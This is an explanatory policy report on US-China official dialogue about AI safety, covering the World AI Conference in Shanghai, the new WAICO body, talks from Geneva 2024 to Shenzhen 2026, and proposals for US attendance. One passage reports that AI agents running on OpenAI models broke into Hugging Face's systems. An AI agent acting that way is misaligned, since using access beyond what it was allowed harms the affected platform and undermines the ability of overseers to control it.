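# US-China AI safety dialogue and proposals for official US participation in the World AI Conference in Shanghai

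## The Shanghai conference and the ways governments talk about AI

The World AI Conference (WAIC) is China's main annual gathering on artificial intelligence. It is held in Shanghai, in recent years in July, and combines a trade fair with a long series of expert talks and, since 2024, a meeting of government representatives on how to govern AI. Some American and Chinese analysts want senior US officials to attend and talk with their Chinese counterparts about AI safety, meaning how to prevent serious harm from the misuse or malfunction of AI systems. The value of such a visit became harder to judge in 2026, when the two governments agreed to an AI dialogue through leaders' summits and trade talks, without using the Shanghai conference. Whether US officials should go, and what they would achieve, depends on which part of the conference they would attend and what kind of talks would follow.

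### From industrial policy to diplomacy

WAIC grew out of China's plans for its AI industry. In 2017 the central government published its first national AI strategy, which aimed to make China the world's main center of AI innovation by 2030, and Shanghai's city government followed within months with a plan for a local industry. The first conference opened in September 2018. According to *Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026), city officials presented it as an event that central bodies had approved and would co-host, including the State Council (China's cabinet) and the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Xi Jinping sent a congratulatory letter calling AI an opportunity that would also raise new issues in law, security, employment and ethics. A year later the city's AI action plan listed the conference among the platforms for attracting innovation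 resources from around the world to Shanghai. The early conferences were oriented toward business. In 2019, for example, Elon Musk and Jack Ma, the founder of the internet company Alibaba, debated the future of AI on stage.

In July 2024, the organizers added a diplomatic meeting to the conference, the High-Level Meeting on Global AI Governance. Premier Li Qiang, the head of China's government, spoke at the opening, and the conference issued a Shanghai Declaration on developing AI, keeping it safe and building a system to govern it.

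Li returned on 26 July 2025 with a larger proposal, a new international body called the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to Geopolitechs (2025), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, he also described AI as a global public good and asked for wider access to existing systems, more joint research, and a governance framework that countries could generally accept. The conference released a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan the same day. Most of the plan concerns industry, data, energy and help for developing countries. Its tenth point covers safety and calls for timely risk assessments, systems for testing AI, and arrangements for sharing information about threats and responding to emergencies.

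Xi attended for the first time in 2026, when the conference ran from 17 to 20 July. He gave the opening keynote, and the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand and UN Secretary-General António Guterres also spoke. The Shanghai government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026) gives a closing tally of official representatives from 102 countries and international organizations, more than 1,100 companies, 1,568 experts and nearly 160 forums. The city, as host, has reasons to count generously, but the conference is clearly large, and Xi's attendance suggests that the Chinese government considers it important.

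### A fair, a set of forums and a meeting of governments

Those totals combine three different events. The most visible is the trade fair, where companies show robots, chips and models and look for buyers and investors. The Shanghai government estimated intended purchases in 2026 at about 20.36 billion yuan, a quarter more than the year before, and the closing ceremony brought agreements on 32 local AI projects worth more than 40.9 billion yuan (about $6 billion). Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy at the think tank New America, described the fair in DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on the 2026 conference. The hall was sweltering and full of visitors, she wrote, many of them there to see humanoid robots, and company booths gave cold water to anyone who scanned a code to follow them.

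The expert forums are smaller and more technical. The ones that Sacks attended dealt with AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. Topics included whether an agent should have legal status, and with it liability, whether a humanoid robot should carry an identity number from the factory to the end of its life so that someone can monitor its safety, and how agents from different countries would work together. An American expert could contribute to such a session without US government involvement.

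The leaders spoke in a separate building, across the street from the fair. The intergovernmental High-Level Meeting took place on 18 July, the day after the opening ceremony. Around 80 countries and international organizations sent representatives, according to a notice from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026). By the official counts, about twenty of the delegations at the conference did not take part in this meeting. The Chinese official whose remarks appear in the notice was an assistant foreign minister, who ranks well below the president and the premier who have given the keynotes.

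A US official who toured the fair would be making a trade visit. The High-Level Meeting is a poor setting for discussing how an AI model might help someone attack a power grid, because officials there listen to speeches, and perhaps give one, in front of some 80 delegations. A confidential talk between the two governments would need a side meeting, which the conference has room for. The Shanghai government counted dozens of bilateral and multilateral exchanges and business talks over the four days. But an invitation to WAIC does not include such a meeting, so the two governments would have to arrange it and its agenda themselves.

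### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China promotes WAICO at the conference, but the two are legally separate. Li proposed the organization in July 2025, and Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed the agreement for China in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, the day before the conference opened. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organization that has its headquarters in Shanghai and follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Caixin Global (2026), a Chinese business news service, places it outside the UN system, although Guterres attended the signing.

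Twenty-nine countries became founding members that day. AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026) lists Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil and Venezuela, plus 10 African and 12 Asian countries, for a total of 28. The twenty-ninth is evidently China, which Forum Macao's *Brazil and China among founding members of international organisation for AI co-operation* (2026) includes among the signers. The founding members therefore include neither the United States nor any European Union country. Several large developing countries signed, including Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and TV BRICS also lists South Africa and Malaysia.

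Vietnam, Iran, Sudan, Brunei, Togo, Georgia, Tanzania and Dominica followed, signing on 30 and 31 July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. By 9 November the ministry's spokesman counted 38 founding members, Cao and Sun (2026) reported for the state news agency Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. He also described getting the organization into operation as work still to be done.

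Official descriptions of WAICO's work are general. The agreement's stated aims include promoting international cooperation and steering AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". The chair's statement, issued by the Chinese hosts at the 2026 conference, gives more concrete priorities. WAICO is to narrow the gap in AI between rich and poor countries by helping the Global South (roughly, the developing countries) build, use and govern the technology. In November, the spokesman also emphasized practical cooperation and training. Safety is among the aims, but Chinese officials have said nothing about WAICO testing advanced models or supervising the companies that build them.

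Outside observers mostly see the organization as a move in the rivalry with Washington. George Chen of the consultancy The Asia Group told the Associated Press that it can be viewed as China's answer to Pax Silica, a US-led arrangement on AI supply chains whose signatories include Japan, the United Kingdom and India (Ng and Chan 2026, *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI*). Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China, writing for DigiChina, sees it as a counterweight to Western-led bodies and a way to bring developing countries onto Chinese AI technology. She adds that China's earlier attempts to found technology governance organizations have not done especially well, and that she will believe this one is making progress when a broader range of countries joins. The membership so far supports her view of the organization's purpose, but it is too early to tell whether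 her doubts about its progress are justified. It gained nine members in under four months, though she would need to see countries outside China's usual circle of partners join.

A US official could attend WAIC without taking part in WAICO, as most of the delegations did in July, but attending would still require some care. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs reported in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026* (2026) that the foreign leaders who spoke at the opening ceremony, including Guterres, congratulated China on the signing and echoed Xi's initiatives. An American speaker would have to expect the ministry to summarize their remarks in a similar way.

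### Safety in Xi's speech and in the chair's statement

Xi's keynote made four points, and safety was the second. In the official English text (*Full text*, 2026), he said that countries should take the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI seriously and put in place laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI stays "always under human control". Near the end he asked for constant improvement in measures "to forestall loss of control". In AI safety, loss of control means that people can no longer correct or stop an AI system.

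Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, a German research institute, wrote in the DigiChina collection that the phrase was Xi's first known mention of loss of control as a risk specific to AI. Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group pointed out that safety had a prominent place in the remarks, whereas Chinese leaders used to mention it at the bottom or in a brief catch-all. She links the change to the progress of Chinese models, which made the dangers of very capable systems seem less remote to Beijing.

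Arcesati also gives the best reason for caution, which is that "control" has several meanings in Chinese AI policy. It can refer to political control, cybersecurity, or a preference for domestic technology, and an essay in the Communist Party's main theory journal, published the day before the speech, leaned toward a broad idea of preserving human judgment and power. Western researchers who talk about loss of control usually mean a system that pursues aims its makers did not intend. Two delegations could therefore agree on the words and later find they had been discussing different problems, which is an argument for long, technically detailed talks. The speech itself offers little detail. Xi gave figures for his promises on development (5,000 training places for developing countries over five years, and a Chinese weather-warning system for 30 countries) but none in the passage on safety.

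In the same passage, Xi urged countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI, an objection China has long made to American-led restrictions on technology. The most important of these restrictions are US export controls, which limit foreign sales of advanced chips, the tools for making them and some AI models. American politicians and companies, including Anthropic, in turn accuse Chinese developers of distilling US models without permission, which means training their own models on the US models' outputs. Ng and Chan report that Beijing calls the accusation "groundless". Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who helped found modern AI, compared distillation to a student learning from a teacher in his 2025 WAIC lecture. Xi's passage covers both safety and the technology dispute, and an American visitor to Shanghai would find it hard to hear about only one of them.

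The chair's statement, which the hosts released on the opening day, is more detailed. Jiemian's *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (2026) has 15 points, and the seventh to the tenth concern safety and security. The seventh repeats Xi's list almost word for word. The eighth warns that frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time, could threaten critical infrastructure in finance, electricity, telecommunications and transportation, and says the leading companies should develop them prudently and deploy them safely. The ninth asks for clear limits on what AI agents may decide and for ways to trace what they have done. The tenth calls for joint action against terrorists, extremists and organized criminals who misuse AI, and for emergency response mechanisms "on a global scale".

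These points are close to concerns that American officials voice about AI and hacking, but they carry little legal weight. A chair's statement is the host's own summary, and delegations do not sign it, so it is weak evidence of what the governments in the room would accept. The United States attended the global AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 and signed its non-binding declaration, though it had refused to sign the previous year's. The head of its delegation still declared, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (quoted in Khaleej Times, *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'*). The United States could evidently attend and even sign while holding that position. The Shanghai conference would not even offer a declaration to sign unless the host changed its practice.

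### Dialogue, negotiation, treaty and hotline

Official dialogue, which diplomats call Track 1, means talks between serving officials who speak for their governments. The officials explain their policies and ask questions, but they may not reach any agreement. For example, after President Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, China's foreign ministry announced that the two heads of state had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments (Xinhua, *China, US agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026). The agreement left open what the talks would produce.

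Participants in unofficial, or Track 2, dialogue are scholars, former officials and company staff, who cannot commit their governments. When serving officials also take part, diplomats call it Track 1.5. One such unofficial dialogue, the International Dialogues on AI Safety, met in Shanghai in the days before WAIC 2025. Participants included Hinton, the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, the Turing Award winner Andrew Yao and Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory. According to Geopolitechs, the resulting text, the Shanghai Consensus, calls for developers to test frontier models thoroughly before release and to tell the authorities when a model passes a dangerous threshold, such as the ability to help a non-expert make biochemical weapons. It also calls for international red lines that outsiders can verify. These proposals were much more specific than Li Qiang's speech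 the next morning, but they did not bind any government.

In a negotiation, unlike in a dialogue, each side bargains for a particular result, usually over a written text. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, which began in 1969 and took more than two years to yield their first limits on missiles. People who object to dialogue with China sometimes have negotiation in mind, with its risk of giving something away. A dialogue can lead to a negotiation, but officials can also hold a dialogue for years without conceding anything.

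A treaty is a written agreement that binds states under international law. A state normally signs it first and then ratifies it through its own constitutional procedure. Wang Yi signed the WAICO agreement in July, and on 6 November the standing committee of China's legislature approved it in a one-sentence decision, which Beijing Daily printed as *全国人民代表大会常务委员会关于批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》的决定* (2026). China was the first member to ratify.

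A hotline is a direct line that two governments keep open for emergencies. The United States and the Soviet Union set one up in 1963, after messages between their leaders had taken hours to arrive during the Cuban missile crisis. It didn't limit weapons or settle disputes, but it was useful because a quick, authentic message can prevent a misreading. The alert channel for serious AI incidents that the United States and China agreed on in 2026 is a similar arrangement. Officials could discuss its design in Shanghai as well as anywhere else, but the channel has to work whenever an incident happens, so it needs staff on both sides all year round.

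## The official US-China dialogue on AI, from Geneva in 2024 to Shenzhen in 2026

The two governments agreed on the alert channel in September 2026, more than two years after their officials first met to talk about AI. The official record before 2026 contains only one dedicated meeting, in Geneva, and one sentence about nuclear weapons from a leaders' meeting in Lima. After a gap of about eighteen months, the two governments held a series of summits and trade talks at which AI was one subject among many. American and Chinese officials often described the same meeting differently, so it matters who announced each result and whether the other government confirmed it.

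### Geneva, May 2024

President Biden and Xi Jinping committed their governments to talks on AI in November 2023, while both were in San Francisco for the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Officials prepared for months and met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. They reached no decisions and issued no joint statement, as most observers had expected, according to China-US Focus' *China and the United States Begin Official AI Dialogue* (2024). Both governments said they were satisfied to have exchanged views.

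The two countries had sent very different delegations, which Geopolitechs compared soon afterward. China's was led by the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, which manages relations with Washington, rather than the ministry's arms control department, which conducts China's international negotiations on AI governance. It also included officials from the Ministry of Science and Technology, the National Development and Reform Commission (the economic planning agency), the Cyberspace Administration (the internet regulator, which also oversees chatbots), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office.

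The National Security Council, the president's security staff in the White House, led the American side jointly with the State Department. The team included senior technology specialists such as Seth Center, then the State Department's acting special envoy for critical and emerging technology.

Geopolitechs infers only from the two lists of delegates that Beijing treated the meeting mainly as part of managing the relationship, much as it had treated climate talks, and that Washington treated it as a professional exchange about the risks of AI. The inference fits what the delegations raised. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China. They gave no details in public, but Geopolitechs takes the complaint to be about surveillance, disinformation and human rights. The Chinese delegation protested against American restrictions on China's AI sector. It also wanted looser limits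 on technology transfers and, as China-US Focus reports, proposed joint research projects. The American delegation had come to discuss risks and could not grant either request, because Washington treats both advanced chips and joint AI development with China as matters of national security.

They also disagreed about where countries should write any rules. The Chinese side wanted the United Nations to be the main channel, with standards based on broad agreement rather than the preferences of the United States and its allies. The Americans did not respond directly. They avoided the words "rules" and "standards" and spoke only of building a "global consensus".

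Experts from the two countries were divided in some of the same ways as the delegations. According to Geopolitechs, whose author sat in on several of their discussions that year, the Americans were preoccupied with whether China took catastrophic risks seriously, such as the use of advanced models to make biological or chemical weapons. Most of the Chinese experts worried more about China's right to develop the technology, and some thought China was already ahead on regulation. Chinese companies had to watermark AI output, use lawful training data and pass safety evaluations, whereas Congress had passed no comparable law and American developers had made only voluntary commitments. Each side therefore had a different reason to doubt the other's seriousness. American questions about bioweapons could seem like a way to avoid discussing chips, while Chinese officials who asked about chips could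 appear unconcerned about bioweapons.

Afterward the Americans called the talks "candid and constructive", the Chinese called them "in-depth, professional, and constructive", and both wanted to continue. In June Nathaniel Fick, the US ambassador for cyberspace and digital policy, said that Washington was interested in further talks, for example to exchange information on how the governments align frontier models with human values. Geopolitechs described Geneva as "dialogue for the sake of dialogue" but still counted it a success, given how tense relations were. That is fair, because a first meeting often does little more than introduce people to one another. But Geneva's value depended on a second meeting, which the governments agreed to hold but did not hold under Biden.

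### The Lima statement on nuclear weapons

Biden held his last meeting with Xi as president in Lima in November 2024, again around an APEC summit. The White House announced that the two sides had affirmed the need for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. According to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*, this was the first time the two countries' leaders had formally agreed that AI should not decide on a nuclear strike.

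The commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. It leaves both militaries free to put AI into the systems around that decision, such as early warning and communications. Sun Chenghao, a security scholar at Tsinghua University in Beijing, considers a total ban on AI in those systems unrealistic. In May 2026 he proposed that the two governments work out detailed procedures for assessing and controlling the risks, and bring in other nuclear powers. Concordia AI's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic* (2026), a newsletter article from an AI safety organization in Beijing, summarizes his argument. Sun calls the Lima commitment an existing consensus between the two countries, which suggests that Chinese specialists accept it as China's position and not only as an American description.

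Supporters of dialogue tend to cite the Lima agreement as proof that talks get results. Concordia AI writes that the Geneva meeting "produced" the agreement later that year. The timing is consistent with this, since Geneva was the only official meeting on AI before Lima, and the officials there may have learned that the subject was safe to raise.

The other evidence is weaker. The published accounts of Geneva mention no progress on nuclear weapons. China's arms control department did not lead its delegation, and a month after the meeting China-US Focus was still suggesting that defense ministries might later join and that arms control talks might take up AI. The United States had already adopted the principle for its own forces in the Defense Department's 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, so it needed only China's agreement and had to give up nothing itself. Two presidents who wanted a result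 from their last meeting could have settled that through their own advisers. Geneva may have helped, but Lima is better evidence that leaders' meetings are useful than that talks among specialists are.

### Beijing in May 2026, and a summer of waiting

After Donald Trump returned to office in January 2025, many people expected a new round of safety talks. His administration was lukewarm about them, according to Geopolitechs, and the two governments argued mostly about chips and computing power. They did not formally discuss AI risks again until 2026.

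Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun announced the AI dialogue on 19 May in answer to a reporter's question, but did not say what it would cover or who would take part. The White House made no formal announcement at that point, and the American confirmation came from two television interviews.

Asked on Fox News whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump said that they had talked about it, that guardrails were hard to arrange between competitors, and that "we want to have some guardrails". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent was more specific on CNBC. He said the "two A.I. superpowers" would start talking and set up a protocol on best practices to keep non-state actors, such as criminals and terrorists, from getting the most powerful models. He pointed to how quickly American models were improving, naming Anthropic's Mythos.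 Concordia AI reports that he ranked the planned talks among the summit's three most important achievements, alongside those on trade and investment.

In May, the governments had agreed to talk but not on a subject. The purpose Bessent gave was limited, since both governments can oppose the spread of dangerous tools to criminals without admitting anything about their own programs. Before the summit, China's ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, had suggested something broader when he spoke of a "race to the top" on safety and of checking the brakes before setting off.

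The leaders signed nothing on AI in Beijing, as Stan (2026) noted in September in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*. The headline is slightly overstated, because both governments had acknowledged a plan to hold talks and their officials did act on it, though slowly. Bessent had said that meetings could begin within four to eight weeks, which would have meant mid-July at the latest.

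In late July, the week after the Shanghai conference, Reuters reported that the talks would take place in September. Quartz (2026) relays the report's details, which came from five people who knew of the plans. Bessent would lead the American delegation, and the meeting would come before Xi's visit to the United States, planned for 24 September. The governments had not settled the place, the agenda or the participants. One of the sources said that China would spend the following month deciding which ministries' officials to send, and Beijing wanted technical rather than political discussions. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, expected the first meeting to try to agree on basic terms, such as a definition of a frontier model.

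When the World AI Conference opened in Shanghai on 17 July 2026, Beijing had evidently not yet chosen its delegation for the AI talks. Senior US officials in the city that week could have met many Chinese officials, but probably none with instructions to negotiate the terms of the dialogue.

### New York and Washington in September 2026

The talks took place in New York on Sunday, 20 September. Vice Premier He Lifeng, who runs China's trade negotiations with the United States, led the Chinese delegation. Bessent and the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, led the US delegation. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), which carries the official Xinhua account, names no one else. Most of that account concerns trade, and only the closing sentence mentions that the teams also discussed AI.

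Bessent called the meeting "very successful", according to CNA's *US Treasury chief says meeting with China on trade, AI 'very successful'* (2026). He gave CNBC a much fuller account, which the Hong Kong site now財經 reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談*. Bessent said that he and He Lifeng had agreed to create a formal dialogue on AI, including an emergency line for safety incidents, and that senior officials would meet again in Shenzhen in about two months. He wanted the two sides to agree on the main risks, and named non-state actors and AI agents that escape control.

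Bessent had not mentioned runaway agents in his remarks in May. Since then, AI agents running on OpenAI's models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share open models. Bessent said that OpenAI's management, "not a group of agents" (in the Chinese report's wording), was responsible, and that the laboratories could slow down at any time. The American agenda had thus moved closer to Xi's concern with loss of control, probably more because of an accident at an American company than because of any Chinese argument.

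Four days after the New York talks, China's commerce ministry spokesman, He Yadong, said the two sides had held their "first dialogue" on AI during the eighth round of trade consultations. The state broadcaster CCTV added that He Lifeng and Bessent were the lead officials for it. The spokesman also said the two teams had reached several points of consensus, but the topics he listed were all economic, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). They included tariff cuts, new councils for trade and investment, and the extension of an arrangement made earlier in Kuala Lumpur. The spokesman did not mention an emergency line.

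Officials of the two countries had already discussed AI in Geneva in 2024. The New York meeting was the first since Trump's return and the first within the trade consultations, where the ministry said the follow-up work would also take place. By calling it the "first", the ministry treated the 2026 dialogue as a new undertaking of the trade negotiators rather than a continuation of the diplomats' earlier talks.

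Xi arrived in the United States on 23 September for a three-day visit. On the morning of their meeting, Trump posted that AI would be a big topic, "but I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that this was China's position too. A few hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and said that the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to manage AI and to keep it always under human control, which was not the position Trump had attributed to China. Roytburg (2026), in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*, compares the two statements and concludes that the administration's public posture and its private diplomacy did not fully match.

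The White House announced the agreement late on Friday, 25 September, in a fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). The agreement established a US-China Super Intelligence Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", as quoted by Stan (2026) in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. The governments would hold the next exchange by November 2026 and open a communication channel for incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that the announcement did not specify which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other.

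The fact sheet covered much besides AI. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) lists, among the other results, the leaders' opposition to tolls on international waterways and their position on an Iranian nuclear weapon.

The incident channel is the best-confirmed result of the 2026 talks. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) attributes the announcement to both governments, which also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their militaries. The summit brought no major breakthrough, but analysts saw value in the working groups it created. The dialogue has a weaker mandate, which is only to exchange views. Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, immediately added that such talks must not "drift toward global governance".

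The dialogue's name can mislead because AI researchers generally use "superintelligence" for a hypothetical system far more capable than people at almost everything, while the Trump administration uses "super intelligence" simply as a new word for AI. The dialogue's subject therefore includes the models that exist today. The White House also announced in its fact sheet that both leaders had agreed to use the term, but Chinese officials have hardly used it. The Chinese summary of the leaders' next meeting, in November, has Xi speaking of "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference is minor, but it shows that later Chinese statements do not always match an agreement the US has announced.

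### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen summit

He, Bessent and Greer spoke again by video on 6 November, with the promised exchange due within weeks. According to CCTV's summary of the call, the Chinese side expressed serious concern about recent American trade restrictions, and both sides promised to keep using the trade consultations. The summary does not mention AI. They may well have discussed it, but if so, Beijing chose not to publicize it.

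Four days later, Bessent gave the fullest American account of the dialogue so far at the anniversary dinner of the National Committee on US-China Relations, a New York nonprofit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) carries Reuters' report of the speech. Bessent said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the two sides to compare best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping the technology subject to human judgment. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries.

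In six months, the stated American aims had grown from keeping models away from criminals to comparing how the two countries test their most advanced systems. The two governments can promise to pursue criminals without revealing much, but a serious exchange on testing requires each to share at least some information about which dangers it looks for and how.

Ambassador Xie spoke at the same dinner. According to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a report by 凤凰网, the website of the Hong Kong broadcaster Phoenix Television, he focused on the relationship as a whole and asked both countries to put cooperation first and handle their differences carefully. The report's details about alerts and model testing all come from Bessent. By then, American officials normally supplied the specifics, mostly in speeches and interviews, and Chinese officials confirmed that there were talks and a general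 wish for safety.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, their third meeting of the year, during the APEC summit there. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) has one sentence on AI. Xi said the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against the risks of AI and keep it always under human control. The summary presents this as Xi's view, not as something the leaders agreed, though it does report an agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship in general.

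The next day Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), which takes his account from Reuters. He then described a narrower commitment, saying that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions" and later that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved. The broader commitment would cover a drone that picks its own target or a ship's defenses firing automatically at an incoming missile, while the narrower one would cover only the start of a large operation, which no government is known to want to leave to a machine.

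Even the narrow version would go beyond Lima, which concerned only nuclear weapons. It would also be a notable step for China, which had declined to sign an American-drafted declaration on the responsible military use of AI that more than fifty governments supported by 2024. But the only evidence for it is one American official's remarks on television, and the Chinese summary does not mention military decisions. Perhaps the leaders agreed and Beijing chose to leave it out, or perhaps Bessent applied Xi's usual phrase about human control to the armed forces. More than a week later, Udinmwen (2026) wrote in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how the understanding would work. Until the Chinese government or a joint text confirms it, it is safest to call it a reported understanding.

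A second claim from Shenzhen deserves less weight. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) puts "minimum guardrails" in quotation marks, as though the leaders had adopted the phrase. BigGo is an aggregator that condenses other outlets' news. The phrase appears neither in Xinhua's summary nor in the Reuters report of Bessent's interview, and it would have been odd for Bessent to omit an agreement on guardrails when listing the trip's achievements. Such an agreement would also be hard to reconcile with Trump's statements. He had been reluctant to add guardrails in September, and on the day of the Shenzhen meeting he rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, as Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported. The phrase is most likely someone's description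 of the talks, and there is no good reason to treat it as agreed wording.

It is also unclear whether the Super Intelligence Dialogue held a formal session in November, with its own delegations and agenda. No firm public evidence of one had appeared by early December 2026. On 17 November, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), from the small news site EconoTimes, still described the talks as upcoming. Bessent had promised a meeting of senior officials in Shenzhen and was there himself, but his reported account of the trip mentions only what the presidents agreed. Xinhua's summary mentions no separate meeting on AI.

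Whether the governments met their deadline also depends on what counts as a session. The Chinese commerce ministry counts the New York meeting on 20 September as the first dialogue, and the White House's phrase "next exchange" implies that there had already been one. If the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen counts as well, the governments met the deadline. But neither government has shown that a session has happened if that means people who understand AI models spending a day or two comparing methods. Trump and Xi expected to meet a fourth time at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, but they already had the tariff cuts and the future of the trade truce to discuss there.

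### Trade negotiators in charge of AI safety

In Geneva, American technology specialists met Chinese diplomats responsible for relations with Washington. In 2026, officials responsible for the economic relationship led both sides. The delegations now matched, mainly because the United States had adopted China's way of organizing the talks.

This arrangement has advantages. Bessent and He can speak to their presidents directly, which few technical officials can do, and in September they had a confirmed incident channel less than a week after their first conversation about AI. They also have a standing reason to meet, because the New York talks were the eighth round of trade consultations and it would be hard for either government to let these lapse. The Geneva dialogue had no regular talks like these to support it, and it ended after one meeting.

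Critics are likely to object first that AI safety is now discussed alongside tariffs and export controls, so either side could offer cooperation on one in return for concessions on another. That risk exists, but it does not come only from the trade negotiators' involvement, since Chinese officials also protested against the chip controls in Geneva, where diplomats led their delegation. There is also little sign so far that Washington has loosened the controls in exchange for the dialogue. The Commerce Department tightened them on 16 November, three days before the leaders met in Shenzhen. That department, under Howard Lutnick, administers the controls, and Bessent had openly disagreed with Lutnick about them, so Bessent could not have traded them away on his own authority.

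A more practical problem is that trade negotiators tend to put urgent trade business ahead of AI. The official Chinese accounts include one sentence on AI for the talks in New York and none for the call of 6 November. If the trade truce broke down, the meetings at which the two sides discuss AI might also stop, just when a misunderstanding about an AI incident would be especially dangerous. The incident channel could survive such a break only if the governments give it its own staff, which they had not announced by mid-November.

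The larger gap is in expertise. A treasury secretary and a vice premier can agree that their countries will compare methods for testing advanced models, but they cannot make the comparison themselves. In the United States, that work falls to specialists such as those at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department office that tests frontier models. China's delegation in Geneva included officials from its technology ministries and its internet regulator. If Beijing sent similar officials to New York after its month of internal consultations, neither government has drawn attention to them. Even Triolo's modest goal for a first meeting, an agreed definition of a frontier model, is a technical question, because officials would have to decide whether to define such models by computing power, test results or what they could help someone do.

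The same goes for the reported understanding on military decisions, because neither Bessent nor He commands any forces. For the understanding to change anything, the two defense ministries would have to say which operations count as major and what a human must do before one begins. The work on military crisis communication that the leaders agreed in September to speed up would be a natural place for that discussion, but neither government has said it will happen there.

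Bessent and He could still lead the dialogue. Senior officials commonly set the direction of talks and leave the details to working groups, but this dialogue has no publicly known working group on AI. Such a group could meet in Geneva, in Shenzhen or around the conference in Shanghai, but Bessent and He would first have to appoint its members and tell them what they may discuss.

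## The proposal to send senior US officials to the Shanghai conference

Many of the Chinese specialists who could join a working group on AI safety attend WAIC in Shanghai every summer, so American analysts who favor contact with China often mention the conference. Their proposals differ considerably, and the best-known ones do not include sending a senior US official.

### What analysts have asked for

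The clearest link between the official dialogue and the conference is a remark in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026). Three days before WAIC opened, MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, wrote that the talks "might commence just before" it. This was a guess about timing, and the talks began two months later in New York. He wanted the two governments to start by sharing information about AI risks and ways of assessing them, "with no expectation at this stage of reaching any agreement", but he did not propose that US officials attend the conference. In May, *Trump-Xi Summit in Beijing Should Make Shared AI Risks a Priority*, by MacCarthy and Schonander, had urged the administration to use the presidents' meeting to call for a government dialogue, so they too were thinking of a leaders' summit.

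Alvin Wang Graylin and Paul Triolo, both fellows at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis, attended the 2026 conference and contributed to a collection about it, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026). Graylin argues for "engagement rather than boycott", referring to WAICO rather than the conference. He suggests that the United States could seek observer status, take part in technical work on AI testing standards, or help align WAICO's programs with a fund the United Nations has proposed. He thinks that ignoring WAICO would leave China to lead on AI assistance for developing countries just as the UN had made that a priority. Triolo writes about the Chinese institutions that test AI models. He wants a continuing exchange with them on testing methods, but does not say which American officials should take part or where it should happen.

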